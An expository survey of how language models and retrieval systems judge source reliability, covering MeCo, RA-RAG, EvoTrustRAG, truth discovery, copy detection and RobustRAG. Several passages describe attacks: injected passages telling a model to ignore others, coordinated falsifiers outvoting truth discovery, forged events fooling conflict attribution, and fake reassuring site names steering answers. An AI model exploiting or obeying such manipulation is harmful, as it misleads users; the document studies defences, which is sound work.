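Training data usually come with some provenance, since most of the text was collected from the web along with its address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method that uses this information with little extra computation. MeCo puts the name of the site (such as en.wikipedia.org) in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The model sees the name but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% of training leaves the names out so that the model also learns to work without them.

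A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match that score. A model trained without the last stage, with site names included throughout, averaged only 50.3% when tested without them.

Two further results make it doubtful that the model had learned which sites to trust. Replacing each site name with a random string gave the same 56.7%. That result alone doesn't rule out learning about trust, because a random string still groups a site's pages together, and a model could learn that one group is unreliable without seeing the site's name. But replacing site names with topics, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%, and a topic doesn't identify a source. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiments can't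 distinguish. The model may learn to give more weight to useful groups of documents, or it may just organise the text better, without learning which groups are useful.

TruthfulQA, the test closest to this subject, asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. MeCo scored 38.5% and the ordinary model 35.2%. The gap could be chance, since each had only one training run and was tested on at most 1,000 questions. The ordinary model trained on more data scored 37.8%.

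Site names also let a user steer the finished model. These are scores on a test of common sense, with different names placed in front of the question:

| Name in front of the question | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7 |
| boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum | 53.6 |
| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 60.9 |

The model has evidently learned that text from a trivia site tends to contain right answers to trivia questions. Invented site names also helped. Gao and colleagues made one up for each of their ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and the average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. A site that doesn't exist has no track record, so the model must have been responding to the words in its name, or to the names of similar sites. Such a signal is easy to fake, because anyone can register a reassuring name.

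In all these cases, the name applied to the whole prompt. None of them gave the model two contradictory documents, one from each site, and asked which was right. The results therefore show that a label can change how a model answers, but not whether it can improve how a model weighs evidence.

Labels in training can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages, where they could control exactly what a label revealed. Five choices between two sets of rules gave 32 possible grammars. Half of the training sentences had labels that revealed one, three or all five of the choices, and the rest had blanks instead. A comparison model saw only blanks. The researchers then gave each model the first few symbols of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it completed the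 sentence grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | 5 symbols given (%) | 10 symbols (%) | 25 symbols (%) | 50 symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

When prompts were long, the models trained with labels did about as well as the others or slightly better. When prompts had only five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to predict from the models' internal activations which grammar a sentence came from. For the models trained with three or five labels, accuracy on very short prompts was near chance. Apparently, these models had relied on the labels to identify the grammar, so they hadn't learned to identify it from a few symbols.

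If real text behaves the same way, a model trained with site names might become worse at telling what kind of source a short, unlabelled snippet came from, and search results contain many such snippets. This is a guess. The sentences in this experiment were strings of symbols, neither true nor false, and Gao and colleagues' models improved on average on real tests without any site names in the prompt.

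Site names leave the model to work out how reliable each source is. A developer could instead train a model on documents labelled as having high, medium or low credibility, and reward it for giving the labels due weight. Models disregarded reliability labels on search results, and this training might correct that. It would also make the model depend on whoever assigns the labels. Suppose claims labelled "high" are right 90% of the time in training, but in use a careless labeller gives the same label to claims that are right 60% of the time. A model that learned the training labels perfectly would then be 90% confident in claims that are right only 60% of the time.

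### Attribution in an agent's notes

Attribution that survives training and prompting can still disappear when a summary replaces an agent's context during a long task. "A post on a drivers' forum on Monday said the bridge might be closed" may become "The bridge is closed". The summary has dropped the source, the date and the doubt, so the agent continues with only an unattributed claim.

The harm this does can be roughly estimated. Suppose half of an agent's notes about closures come from the council, with a reliability of 0.9, and half from the forum, with a reliability of 0.55. Suppose also that the bridge is as likely to be closed as open before the agent reads anything.

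| Note that the agent reads | Probability that the bridge is closed |
|---|---|
| "The council announced a closure" | 0.90 |
| "A forum post reported a closure" | 0.55 |
| "The bridge is closed", source unknown | 0.73 |

The last figure uses the average of the two reliabilities, 0.725, which is the best an agent can do with one note and no source. With this average, the agent trusts the forum too much and the council too little. If it takes a detour only when a closure is at least 80% likely, it won't take one even when the council reported the closure. The figure also assumes that the agent allows for the missing source. An agent that treated its own notes as observations would be certain of the closure in both cases.

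A note without a source can also lead the agent to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the agent writes "The bridge is closed" after reading the council's notice, then searches again later and finds the same notice. If it treats the note and the notice as independent reports, it multiplies their likelihood ratios of 2.6 and 9 to get about 23, and the probability of a closure rises to 0.96. The probability should have stayed at 0.90, because the agent has read one notice twice. If the note had included "council notice, 3 March", the agent could have seen that both reports came from the same source.

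Dates and hedges need the same care. "The council will close the bridge on 8 March if winds exceed 50 miles an hour" can lose its condition in one summary and its date in the next. Small losses add up. If each round of summarising drops the source from one note in ten, at random, only about 35% of the notes will have a source after ten rounds.

A summary can also name the wrong source, which is worse than naming none. In the OpenAI case described earlier, a summary added a word limit that nobody had asked for, and the model followed it. A summary could misattribute a fact in a similar way. If it credits the forum's rumour to the council, the agent will give the rumour a probability of 0.90 and have no reason to check it.

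The safest arrangement is for the software that runs the agent to keep track of sources, rather than the model. The software can record which page or tool each text came from and when it arrived, store this with every note alongside a link to the original wording, and restore it after each summary. The model then has to preserve only a reference number. This takes up room in the context and is hardly worthwhile for a task of a few minutes. But if an agent works for days, or saves notes about a user for months, these records can help a later step find out whether "the bridge is closed" came from the council, a forum, or the agent's own guess.

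## Estimating the reliability of unknown sources

The 0.28 probability that the bridge was open depended on invented reliabilities. An assistant that knows nothing about its sources has no such figures. If each source has made one report, and learning about one source reveals nothing about another, the odds rule needs only each source's *expected reliability*, the average over the values it might have. The result depends heavily on that average:

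| Expected reliability | Probability of "open" |
|---|---|
| Council 0.9, route planner 0.7, system prompt 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 for every source | 0.70 |
| 0.5 for every source | 0.50 |

If every source is assigned a reliability of 0.7, two "open" reports outweigh one "closed" report. At 0.5, even a thousand closure notices would leave an even prior unchanged, because this value assumes that a source is as likely to be usually wrong as usually right. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) asks models to judge a reporter whose reliability is unstated, and counts an estimate of 0.5 as not assessing the reporter.

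Attributing each claim to its source keeps the calculation consistent in all three rows, but it doesn't determine which row is right. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows how much this matters by testing an agent memory that updates its beliefs by Bayesian rules. When the software gave every claim the same reliability, the memory scored 67.1, below the 73.5 for keeping the latest value. When the software supplied reliabilities that reflected how trustworthy each source was, the memory scored 100, against 74.3 for keeping the latest value.

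Developers can assign a reliability value to each type of source in advance. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's search score by the value for its source type. This gives an unfamiliar page a starting value, but all sources of one type get the same value, even if some are much more reliable than others.

### Surprising reports

An assistant can learn something about a source from a single report. Suppose a forum user posts that a bridge is closed, and the bridge is closed on 5% of days. The assistant doesn't know the user's reliability r, so it uses a Beta(2,1) distribution, with density 2r between 0 and 1, which makes higher values more probable and has a mean of 2/3. The likelihood ratio is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, so the probability of a closure rises from 0.05 to 0.095.

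The same report changes the expected reliability to

[0.05 × E(r²) + 0.95 × E(r(1 − r))] / [0.05 × E(r) + 0.95 × E(1 − r)]

where E is the average under the Beta(2,1) distribution. The four averages are 1/2, 1/6, 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 0.183/0.35, or about 0.52. The user's expected reliability has fallen from 0.67 to 0.52, because a mistake is a more likely explanation of the post than a closure. If closures were as common as open days, it would have stayed at 0.67.

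Further posts from other users, with independent errors, eventually reverse the fall:

| Users reporting a closure | Probability of a closure | Expected reliability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

In a different model, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable witness always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. If the forum user has a one-in-three chance of being reliable and otherwise tosses a coin, the results for one post are the same as before, 0.095 and 0.52. The chance that the user is reliable falls from 0.33 to 0.05.

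The two models give different results over a longer record. One proven error shows that a Bovens–Hartmann witness is unreliable, and after that its reports provide no evidence. Under the Beta distribution, a source with many proven errors becomes useful again because the assistant can believe the opposite of its reports. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares several such models in simulations and finds both surprising similarities and relevant differences.

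*Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses reports that are "too odd not to be true". An implausible report from several independent witnesses can be more credible than a plausible one. Suppose exactly one of a county's 100 bridges is closed, and each forum user either knows which (one chance in three) or names a bridge at random. If one post names a bridge, the probability that it is the closed one is 0.34, and if two posts name it, the probability is 0.96. With only two bridges in the county, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.80. Two people guessing at random would rarely name the same bridge out of 100, so their agreement is stronger evidence in the larger county, even though the claim was less plausible at the start.

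### Estimating answers and reliabilities together

When the same sources answer many questions, a system can estimate their reliability from how often they agree. Methods of *truth discovery* estimate the answers and the reliabilities together. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual loop. It starts by giving each source a weight, often equal, and infers each answer by a weighted vote. It then raises the weights of the sources that gave the inferred answers, votes again, and repeats until little changes.

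They illustrate the aim with three sources that disagree about where six politicians were born:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Majority vote | Truth discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland | Virginia | Virginia |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai | Delhi (random) | Porbandar |
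| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya | Kenya | Hawaii |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York | New York | New York |

The last column is correct, and it includes two answers that only Source 2 gave, but these 18 reports can't show that Source 2 is better than Source 3. Sources 2 and 3 agree on three politicians, Source 1 agrees with Source 2 on Washington and with Source 3 on Obama, and all three differ on Gandhi. Swapping Source 2 with Source 3 and Washington with Obama leaves this pattern of agreement unchanged. A method that happens to break the tie over Gandhi in favour of Mumbai could therefore rate Source 3 as always right, which would put Obama's birth in Kenya and Washington's in Maryland. Readers can see that this is wrong only because they already know some of the answers.

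The idea of estimating source reliability and the true answers together predates the web. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the patients' true responses. Their algorithm uses the current error rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer, much as the odds rule does. It then recalculates the error rates from those probabilities, so that an answer with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a case, and repeats both steps. They call this a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the records most probable.

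The full model gives each source a separate rate for every kind of mistake. When sources report whether a bridge is closed, each has one rate for false closures and another for missed closures, which is useful for a council that rarely announces a false closure. With L possible answers, each source has L(L − 1) rates, or 20 for five answers. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, that is, it fits chance patterns as if they were real. The simplest version has a single reliability per source.

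All these versions assume that sources err independently, which is false when sources copy one another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplification of reality that has nevertheless proved very useful.

### The mirror image

With three independent sources and yes-or-no questions, simple algebra shows how far agreement can take us. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

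q = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

Let c = 2r − 1, which is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that is right half the time and −1 for one that is always wrong. The equation then becomes 2q − 1 = c₁c₂.

Suppose sources A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The products of their c values are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last leaves the square of A's value:

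c_A² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

If c_A is 0.8, then c_B is 0.6 and c_C is 0.2, and the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. But c_A could also be −0.8, which would make the reliabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Both sets of reliabilities produce the same agreement rates, because sources that are usually wrong on yes-or-no questions also tend to agree. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses the same formula, which gives the size of each source's c but not its sign.

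The choice of sign changes which answer is more probable. If A reports that the bridge is closed while B and C report that it is open, then with an even prior, the first set of reliabilities gives "open" a probability of 0.40, and the mirror-image set gives it 0.60. More reports on questions whose answers haven't been checked can't show which set is right.

Estimating the reliability of unknown sources usually requires an assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three common ones: that every source has a reliability of at least 0.5, that the sources' average reliability is at least 0.5, or that one named source has a reliability of at least 0.5. These assumptions are reasonable for council notices, but less reasonable for a question on which most people share a misconception.

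Checking a few answers is better. If someone drives to the bridge on two days and finds A was right both times, the evidence favours the first set over its mirror image by (0.9/0.1)², or 81 to 1. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) includes this kind of calibration among its strategies for learning from an instrument that may be faulty.

Knowing how often the bridge is open also helps. If it is open on 95% of days, A will report "open" on 86% of days with a reliability of 0.9, but on 14% with a reliability of 0.1. Reliability is even easier to estimate from questions with many possible answers, because sources that make mistakes independently seldom give the same wrong answer.

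Even with the sign settled, the estimates need a lot of data when some sources are weak. Suppose the agreement rates above come from 100 questions, and by chance B and C agree on 53 of them instead of 56. The formula then gives c_A² = 1.28, which would make A right more than 100% of the time. *Fast and Three-rious* proves an upper bound on the estimation error, and this bound grows with the fifth power of 1/c for the weakest source. Halving that source's c multiplies the bound by 32, and quadrupling the data only halves it.

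Moderate errors in reliability estimates do little harm if the estimates are right on average. In *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied votes on yes-or-no questions in which each source is weighted by its log likelihood ratio, log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the probability that the source is right. They proved that with unbiased estimates of r, a decision maker is right as often as the estimates predict, and only slightly less often than with the true values. They also recommend ignoring sources with r below 0.5 instead of reversing their reports, because a malicious source that expects to be reversed can mislead the vote by telling the truth.

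It is hard to tell whether a truth discovery method is working, since people use these methods when they lack the answers. In *From Appearance to Essence*, Fang, Sheng and colleagues (2017) ranked twelve methods on synthetic data, varying how many of the true answers they used for scoring. The ranking was not fully correct until they used 60% of the answers. Most of the standard real datasets they list have known answers for under 10% of their questions, and one has them for only 0.069%. They propose choosing the method whose output makes the observed reports most probable. In the yes-or-no example with an even prior, this can't distinguish the correct solution from its mirror image, because both make the reports equally probable.

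### RA-RAG

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied truth discovery to documents retrieved for a language model. Its system, RA-RAG, rates its sources, then uses the ratings to answer users' questions.

To rate the sources, it turns claims in their documents into questions, such as "What causes COVID-19?". For each question, it searches each source and has a language model answer from that source's documents alone, or reply "I don't know". A second model checks each answer against the documents and changes unsupported answers to "I don't know". A third model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018".

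The loop then runs as follows:

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. A weighted vote selects an answer to each question.
3. Each source's estimated reliability w becomes the share of its answers that match the selected ones, leaving out "I don't know".
4. The source's new weight is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the weights settle or the loop reaches a set limit.

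RA-RAG queries sources from most to least reliable until four have answered, then takes a weighted vote. In one example, the question is when the eighth season of *Shameless* returns. Two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 give November 2018, one with 0.89 gives November 2017, and three have no answer. A majority vote selects 2018. With six sources, the two answers for 2018 have weights of 0.56 and 0.92, and the answer for 2017 has a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG correctly selects 2017.

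Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on three question sets, with simulated sources that each covered 60% of the questions. They used 200 questions from each set to estimate reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy. When the sources' reliabilities varied around an average of 0.6, RA-RAG beat majority voting and ordinary retrieval, and nearly matched a vote that used the true reliabilities.

In a harsher test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Majority voting performed much worse once more than four sources were unreliable, but RA-RAG still performed well, even though it also starts by giving every source an equal vote. The open-ended questions may have helped, since unreliable sources outvote reliable ones only when they give the same wrong answer.

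With 1,000 sources, consulting four of them cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9 and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources whether or not they covered the question gave an accuracy of 68.9%.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account that shares breaking news. For each claim, GPT-4o-mini read 20 results from Google News and judged whether the claim was true. Hwang and colleagues compared their findings with PolitiFact's verdicts for the politicians and with their own checks for the account.

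| | Claims | Estimated reliability | Reliability according to checks | Correct judgements (%) | Always giving the commoner verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9 | 83.5 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2 | 60.6 |
| Social media account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5 | 73.8 |

The last column, calculated from the counts of true and false claims, shows that the method added much more for Politician B than for the social media account. Hwang and colleagues attribute the account's lower score to a shortage of other reports on very recent events. For the politicians, the search results may have included the fact-checks themselves, which would make the task easier. PolitiFact chooses which claims to check, so 0.165 is not the share of true statements among all those Politician A made.

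RA-RAG needs several sources on the same topic, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics often lack them. It also rates sources in advance, so an account could keep a high rating after someone hacks it. A single score per source also hides differences in how reliable the source is on different subjects. A separate score for each subject would help, but each would be based on fewer questions.

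### EvoTrustRAG

Some conflicts involve pages from sources that a system has never seen before and will never see again. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this case. It searches the retrieved text for an explanation of why the sources disagree, instead of rating the sources. It uses no source reputations, earlier copies of the documents or outside fact-checks.

In one example, a 2015 guideline recommends 50 mg of a drug and a 2026 guideline recommends 100 mg. EvoTrustRAG can attribute such a conflict to a real change over time or to manipulation of either claim. If it finds neither, it labels the conflict unresolved.

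The method extracts each claim and the exact words that support it, then scores the explanations from 0 to 1. The score for a real change is the strength of the evidence that one claim came before the other, multiplied by the strength of the evidence that a specific event, such as a published revision, connects them. The score for manipulation is 1 minus the average quality of a claim's support. Support is good if passages back the claim with different reasoning and the claim fits related facts. An explanation must score at least 0.75 and beat the next best by at least 0.25.

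Suppose the evidence for the order of the guidelines scores 1 and the evidence for a revision scores 0.75, so a real change scores 0.75. If both doses have good support and manipulation scores 0.25 for each, the system accepts the change. If the support for 100 mg instead consists of near-identical passages and scores 0.25 and 0.5 on the two tests, manipulation of that claim scores 0.625. A real change then leads by only 0.125, which is too little for the system to resolve the conflict.

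When more than two claims conflict, the system also drops explanations that can't be true together. If a value really changed, the system then keeps both the current and past values. It moves suspected manipulation into a separate block for auditing, and leaves unresolved conflicts in the main context with a marker. A final check rejects answers that silently pick one side of an unresolved conflict that matters to the question.

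Nie and colleagues built 2,400 test conflicts, divided equally among four labels, including a separate label for manipulation of each claim. With Qwen 2.5 7B, EvoTrustRAG achieved an attribution F1 score of 79.1, averaged over the labels. The best competing method, which was not designed for this task, scored 72.2. Qwen scored 61.8 when asked directly to choose a label. EvoTrustRAG misclassified manipulation as a real change in 7.4% of cases, compared with 22.1% when Qwen was asked directly.

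On a separate set of conflicts from existing benchmarks, EvoTrustRAG's answer accuracy was only slightly higher than the best competitor's, at 81.4% compared with 80.2%. It also answered fewer questions than any other method in the evaluation of how it handled evidence, at 82.7%.

The attribution test probably overstates EvoTrustRAG's performance, because Nie and colleagues wrote the real changes to include a connecting event and the manipulations to lack a verified one, which is close to what the system scores. Surface cues alone gave only 36.8, so the wording did not simply reveal the labels. Adding a fabricated date or event to the manipulations raised the share that EvoTrustRAG mistook for real changes to 8.6%, and more elaborate forgeries raised it to 16.0%. If every retrieved passage supports the same false value, the system can't recover the true one, because the text no longer contains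 a conflict.

EvoTrustRAG therefore still depends on an assumption about unknown sources, namely that false claims usually come with worse support than true ones.

### Whether models learn whom to trust

A language model might learn the reliability of sources during training without anyone calculating it. An early experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) suggested that this is possible. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about the aliases. The training data also contained definitions linking each alias to a name, each beginning with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers to the questions, and definitions with the other never did.

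The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings, so the model must have learned the difference in the first round. The researchers called this *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

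The effect was small, and the data were artificial. When the model had to name the person behind an alias, definitions with a tag it had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. The model also absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag when the tags were right 95% of the time.

Newer models show little sign of having learned which real websites to trust. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a news site gave a specific figure and asked again. They rated each site's reliability by combining existing indexes. For every model, the correlation between this rating and how far the model's answer moved was between 0.02 and 0.06. Larger and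 newer models were better at resisting figures that would take their answers further from the truth, but no better at weighing sources by reliability.

This happens partly because models misjudge the sites and partly because they don't use their judgements. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate a site before answering, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the combined index. How far the models then moved their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the index. The test is also a little artificial, since a news site's general reliability may be a poor guide to whether it has the right teacher-to-pupil ratio for Haiti in 1984.

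Giving the model a source's track record works better, though not as well as it should. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models follow a source more often as its stated past accuracy rises. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compared how much models shift in response to a source's hint with how much they should, using questions with four options. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance on these questions, so its hint should have no effect, and a hint from a less accurate source should make the model less likely to choose the hinted answer. Versions of Qwen and Gemma moved towards the hint in both cases.

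*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tries to make a model use other models' track records by splitting the task in two. The model first reads the other models' past answers and writes a profile of each model's reliability, without seeing the current question. It sees their new answers only after writing the profiles, and then combines them. This order prevents it from trusting whichever new answer sounds most plausible and adjusting the profiles to match.

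A model may also judge a source unevenly even when its record is clear. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game in which a player chooses between two buttons, one of which earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result. After round 4, the buttons may swap, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen. Swapped buttons with an honest scorekeeper produce the same reports as unchanged buttons with a lying one. This is the mirror-image problem with a single source, and playing more rounds doesn't resolve it.

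Nik Khah then added one verified result from round 5 or 6, printed beside the scorekeeper's report of that round. If the two match, the scorekeeper is honest, and if they differ, it is lying. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, buttons unchanged | 93.4 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Lying, buttons swapped | 93.8 | 100 | 99.6 |
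| Honest, buttons unchanged | 84.4 | 61.7 | 74.2 |
| Honest, buttons swapped | 75.8 | 41.8 | 52.3 |

The models identified nearly all the lying scorekeepers but also classified many honest ones as liars. Irrelevant details affected how the models classified honest scorekeepers. The Qwen models did worse when the verified result came from round 6 instead of round 5, and Llama did worse when the later of the two answer letters stood for "honest".

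The 61.7% is the clearest figure because Qwen 72B answered those cases perfectly when the prompt stated what had happened, so it had understood the question. The results for honest scorekeepers with swapped buttons are weaker evidence about the two largest models, which made mistakes even when the prompt gave the answer. All three models date from 2024 and had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. A current model that can work through the comparison may do much better.

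False accusations matter most when liars are rare. If one scorekeeper in ten lied and the buttons never swapped, about 78% of the scorekeepers labeled as liars at Qwen 72B's error rates would be honest.

The models also failed to act on correct verdicts. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah showed them the scorekeeper's reports on two new buttons and asked which one produced a reward. When the Qwen models had correctly identified the scorekeeper as a liar, they still took its report at face value more than 80% of the time.

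Comparing a source's report with a verified result takes one line of code. A developer who has verified results can have software keep a running score for each source and give the scores to the model, although the model may still weigh them incorrectly.

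## Copied, coordinated and strategic sources

Methods that estimate reliability from agreement usually assume *independent errors*, meaning that, given the truth, one source's mistakes don't help predict another's. Accurate sources agree most of the time even when they are independent, so agreement indicates dependence only when it is more frequent than their accuracy explains.

Sources with different authors or web addresses aren't necessarily independent. Suppose ten news sites report that a bridge is closed, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the ten reports together multiply the odds of a closure by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If all ten sites printed one press release without checking it, the reports together multiply the odds by only 4. A site that does check the release adds some evidence. If its editors print 90% of true releases and 60% of false ones,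 their decision to print it multiplies the odds by another 1.5.

Sources can also share an error without copying one another. Five site owners might each ask the same language model when a bridge was built, then publish its wrong answer in five different wordings. Huang makes a similar point about sampling one model repeatedly, which can produce agreement without independent evidence. Conversely, two sources on the same website may well have independent errors, as when a council publishes both an inspector's report and readings from a sensor on the barrier.

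*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions false reports that spread through copying, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines. Language models are ill-suited to discounting such copies, since repetition sways them even when the repeated text is attributed to the same source.

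### How copies come to look reliable

Suppose source A is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, while B and C take all their answers from an agency that is right on 60%. A agrees with each of them on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of questions, and B and C always agree. The three-source formula then gives

c_B² = 0.16 × 1 / 0.16 = 1

c_A² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1 = 0.0256

Taking the positive roots gives an estimated reliability of 1.0 for B and C and 0.58 for A. Partial copying also distorts the estimates. In the last column, C takes half its answers from the agency and finds the rest itself, with the same reliability of 0.6.

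| Source | True reliability | Estimate when B and C copy everything | Estimate when C copies half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Suppose A reports that a bridge is closed, while B and C report that it is open. With an even prior, the correct probability that the bridge is closed is 0.86, but the estimates from full copying imply that it is certainly open.

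Collecting more reports doesn't correct this, because if the right answer is "yes" as often as "no", two perfect sources and a third with reliability 0.58 would produce the same pattern of reports. RA-RAG's voting loop would arrive at the same wrong figures, because B and C outvote A from the first round.

### Shared errors as evidence of copying

Mistakes can reveal copying because there are usually many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a test in 2009. Let ε be the probability that a source's own answer is wrong, n the number of possible false answers, and c the probability that a copier copies a given answer. The probability that two sources give the same false answer is

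- ε²/n if they are independent
- cε + (1 − c)ε²/n if one copies from the other

Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio for copying. The table uses ε = 0.2 and c = 0.8, which Dong and colleagues used for real data, along with n = 100. The last column uses the same formula with n = 1, the yes-or-no case.

| On one question, the two sources give | Ratio with 100 false answers | Ratio with one false answer |
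|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 400 | 4.2 |
| Different answers | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A single shared error can outweigh several differences as evidence of copying, but it carries much less weight on yes-or-no questions. To check whether two sites copy from each other, a system should compare the dates, weights and names they give, not just whether they list bridges as open.

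*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which sources list the capitals of US states. Two sources agree on four capitals, all correct, and the probability that they are independent is 0.79. Another two also agree on four capitals, but three are wrong, such as "Atlantic" for New Jersey, and that probability is 0.00004.

The test requires knowing which answers are false, which is what the system is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which sources copy and estimating the answers, giving likely copiers' votes less weight in the second step. In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is always right, and the fourth and fifth copied the third, adding some errors. A simple vote gets three employers wrong. Discounting the copies leaves one wrong, which is corrected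 by also giving more weight to accurate sources.

If the system votes before it checks for copying, a widely copied source wins the vote, and its errors look true because its copiers repeat them.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, checking 100 books against their covers. A simple vote was right for 71% of the books. Estimating each store's accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%, or 89% when similar spellings were also allowed for. A vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right for 58% of the books, so those stores were not especially accurate. In simulations where 80% of sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but did not account for copying did worse than a simple vote, as the three-source example would suggest.

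Copy detection works only when two sources have answered many of the same questions in a form that software can match. Even among the bookstores, only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs had at least ten books in common. A web search may return ten pages that the system has never seen, all on one question. Li and colleagues point out in their survey of truth discovery that the method also has trouble when sources copy from a good source, because they share few errors. Missing such copying does little harm until the good source makes a mistake and the system counts it several times.

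Deliberate deception is a greater problem. Dong and colleagues added a group of falsifiers to 25 ordinary sources. The falsifiers all gave the same false answer to one question and copied some or all of their other answers from a lead falsifier. A group of 1,000 could not change the result when they copied all those answers, but six could when they copied half and picked the rest at random. Four were enough when the lead answered all the other questions correctly and the others copied 80% of its answers.

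### Answering from each passage separately

When there is no track record, a system can at least limit how much any one passage affects the answer. If all the passages share one context, one passage can contain an instruction to ignore the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage, or small group of passages, separately and then combining the answers.

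For multiple-choice questions, the system can count one vote per passage. Suppose at most one of ten passages is bad. If the other nine split six to three, the bad passage can at most narrow the vote to six to four, whatever it contains. In general, bad passages can't change the answer if its lead among the good passages is larger than the number of bad ones.

Free text is harder, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. For short answers, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each response and counts each keyword at most once per response. It then has the model answer again from the common keywords, without the passages. For longer texts, it adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate passages, so one bad passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

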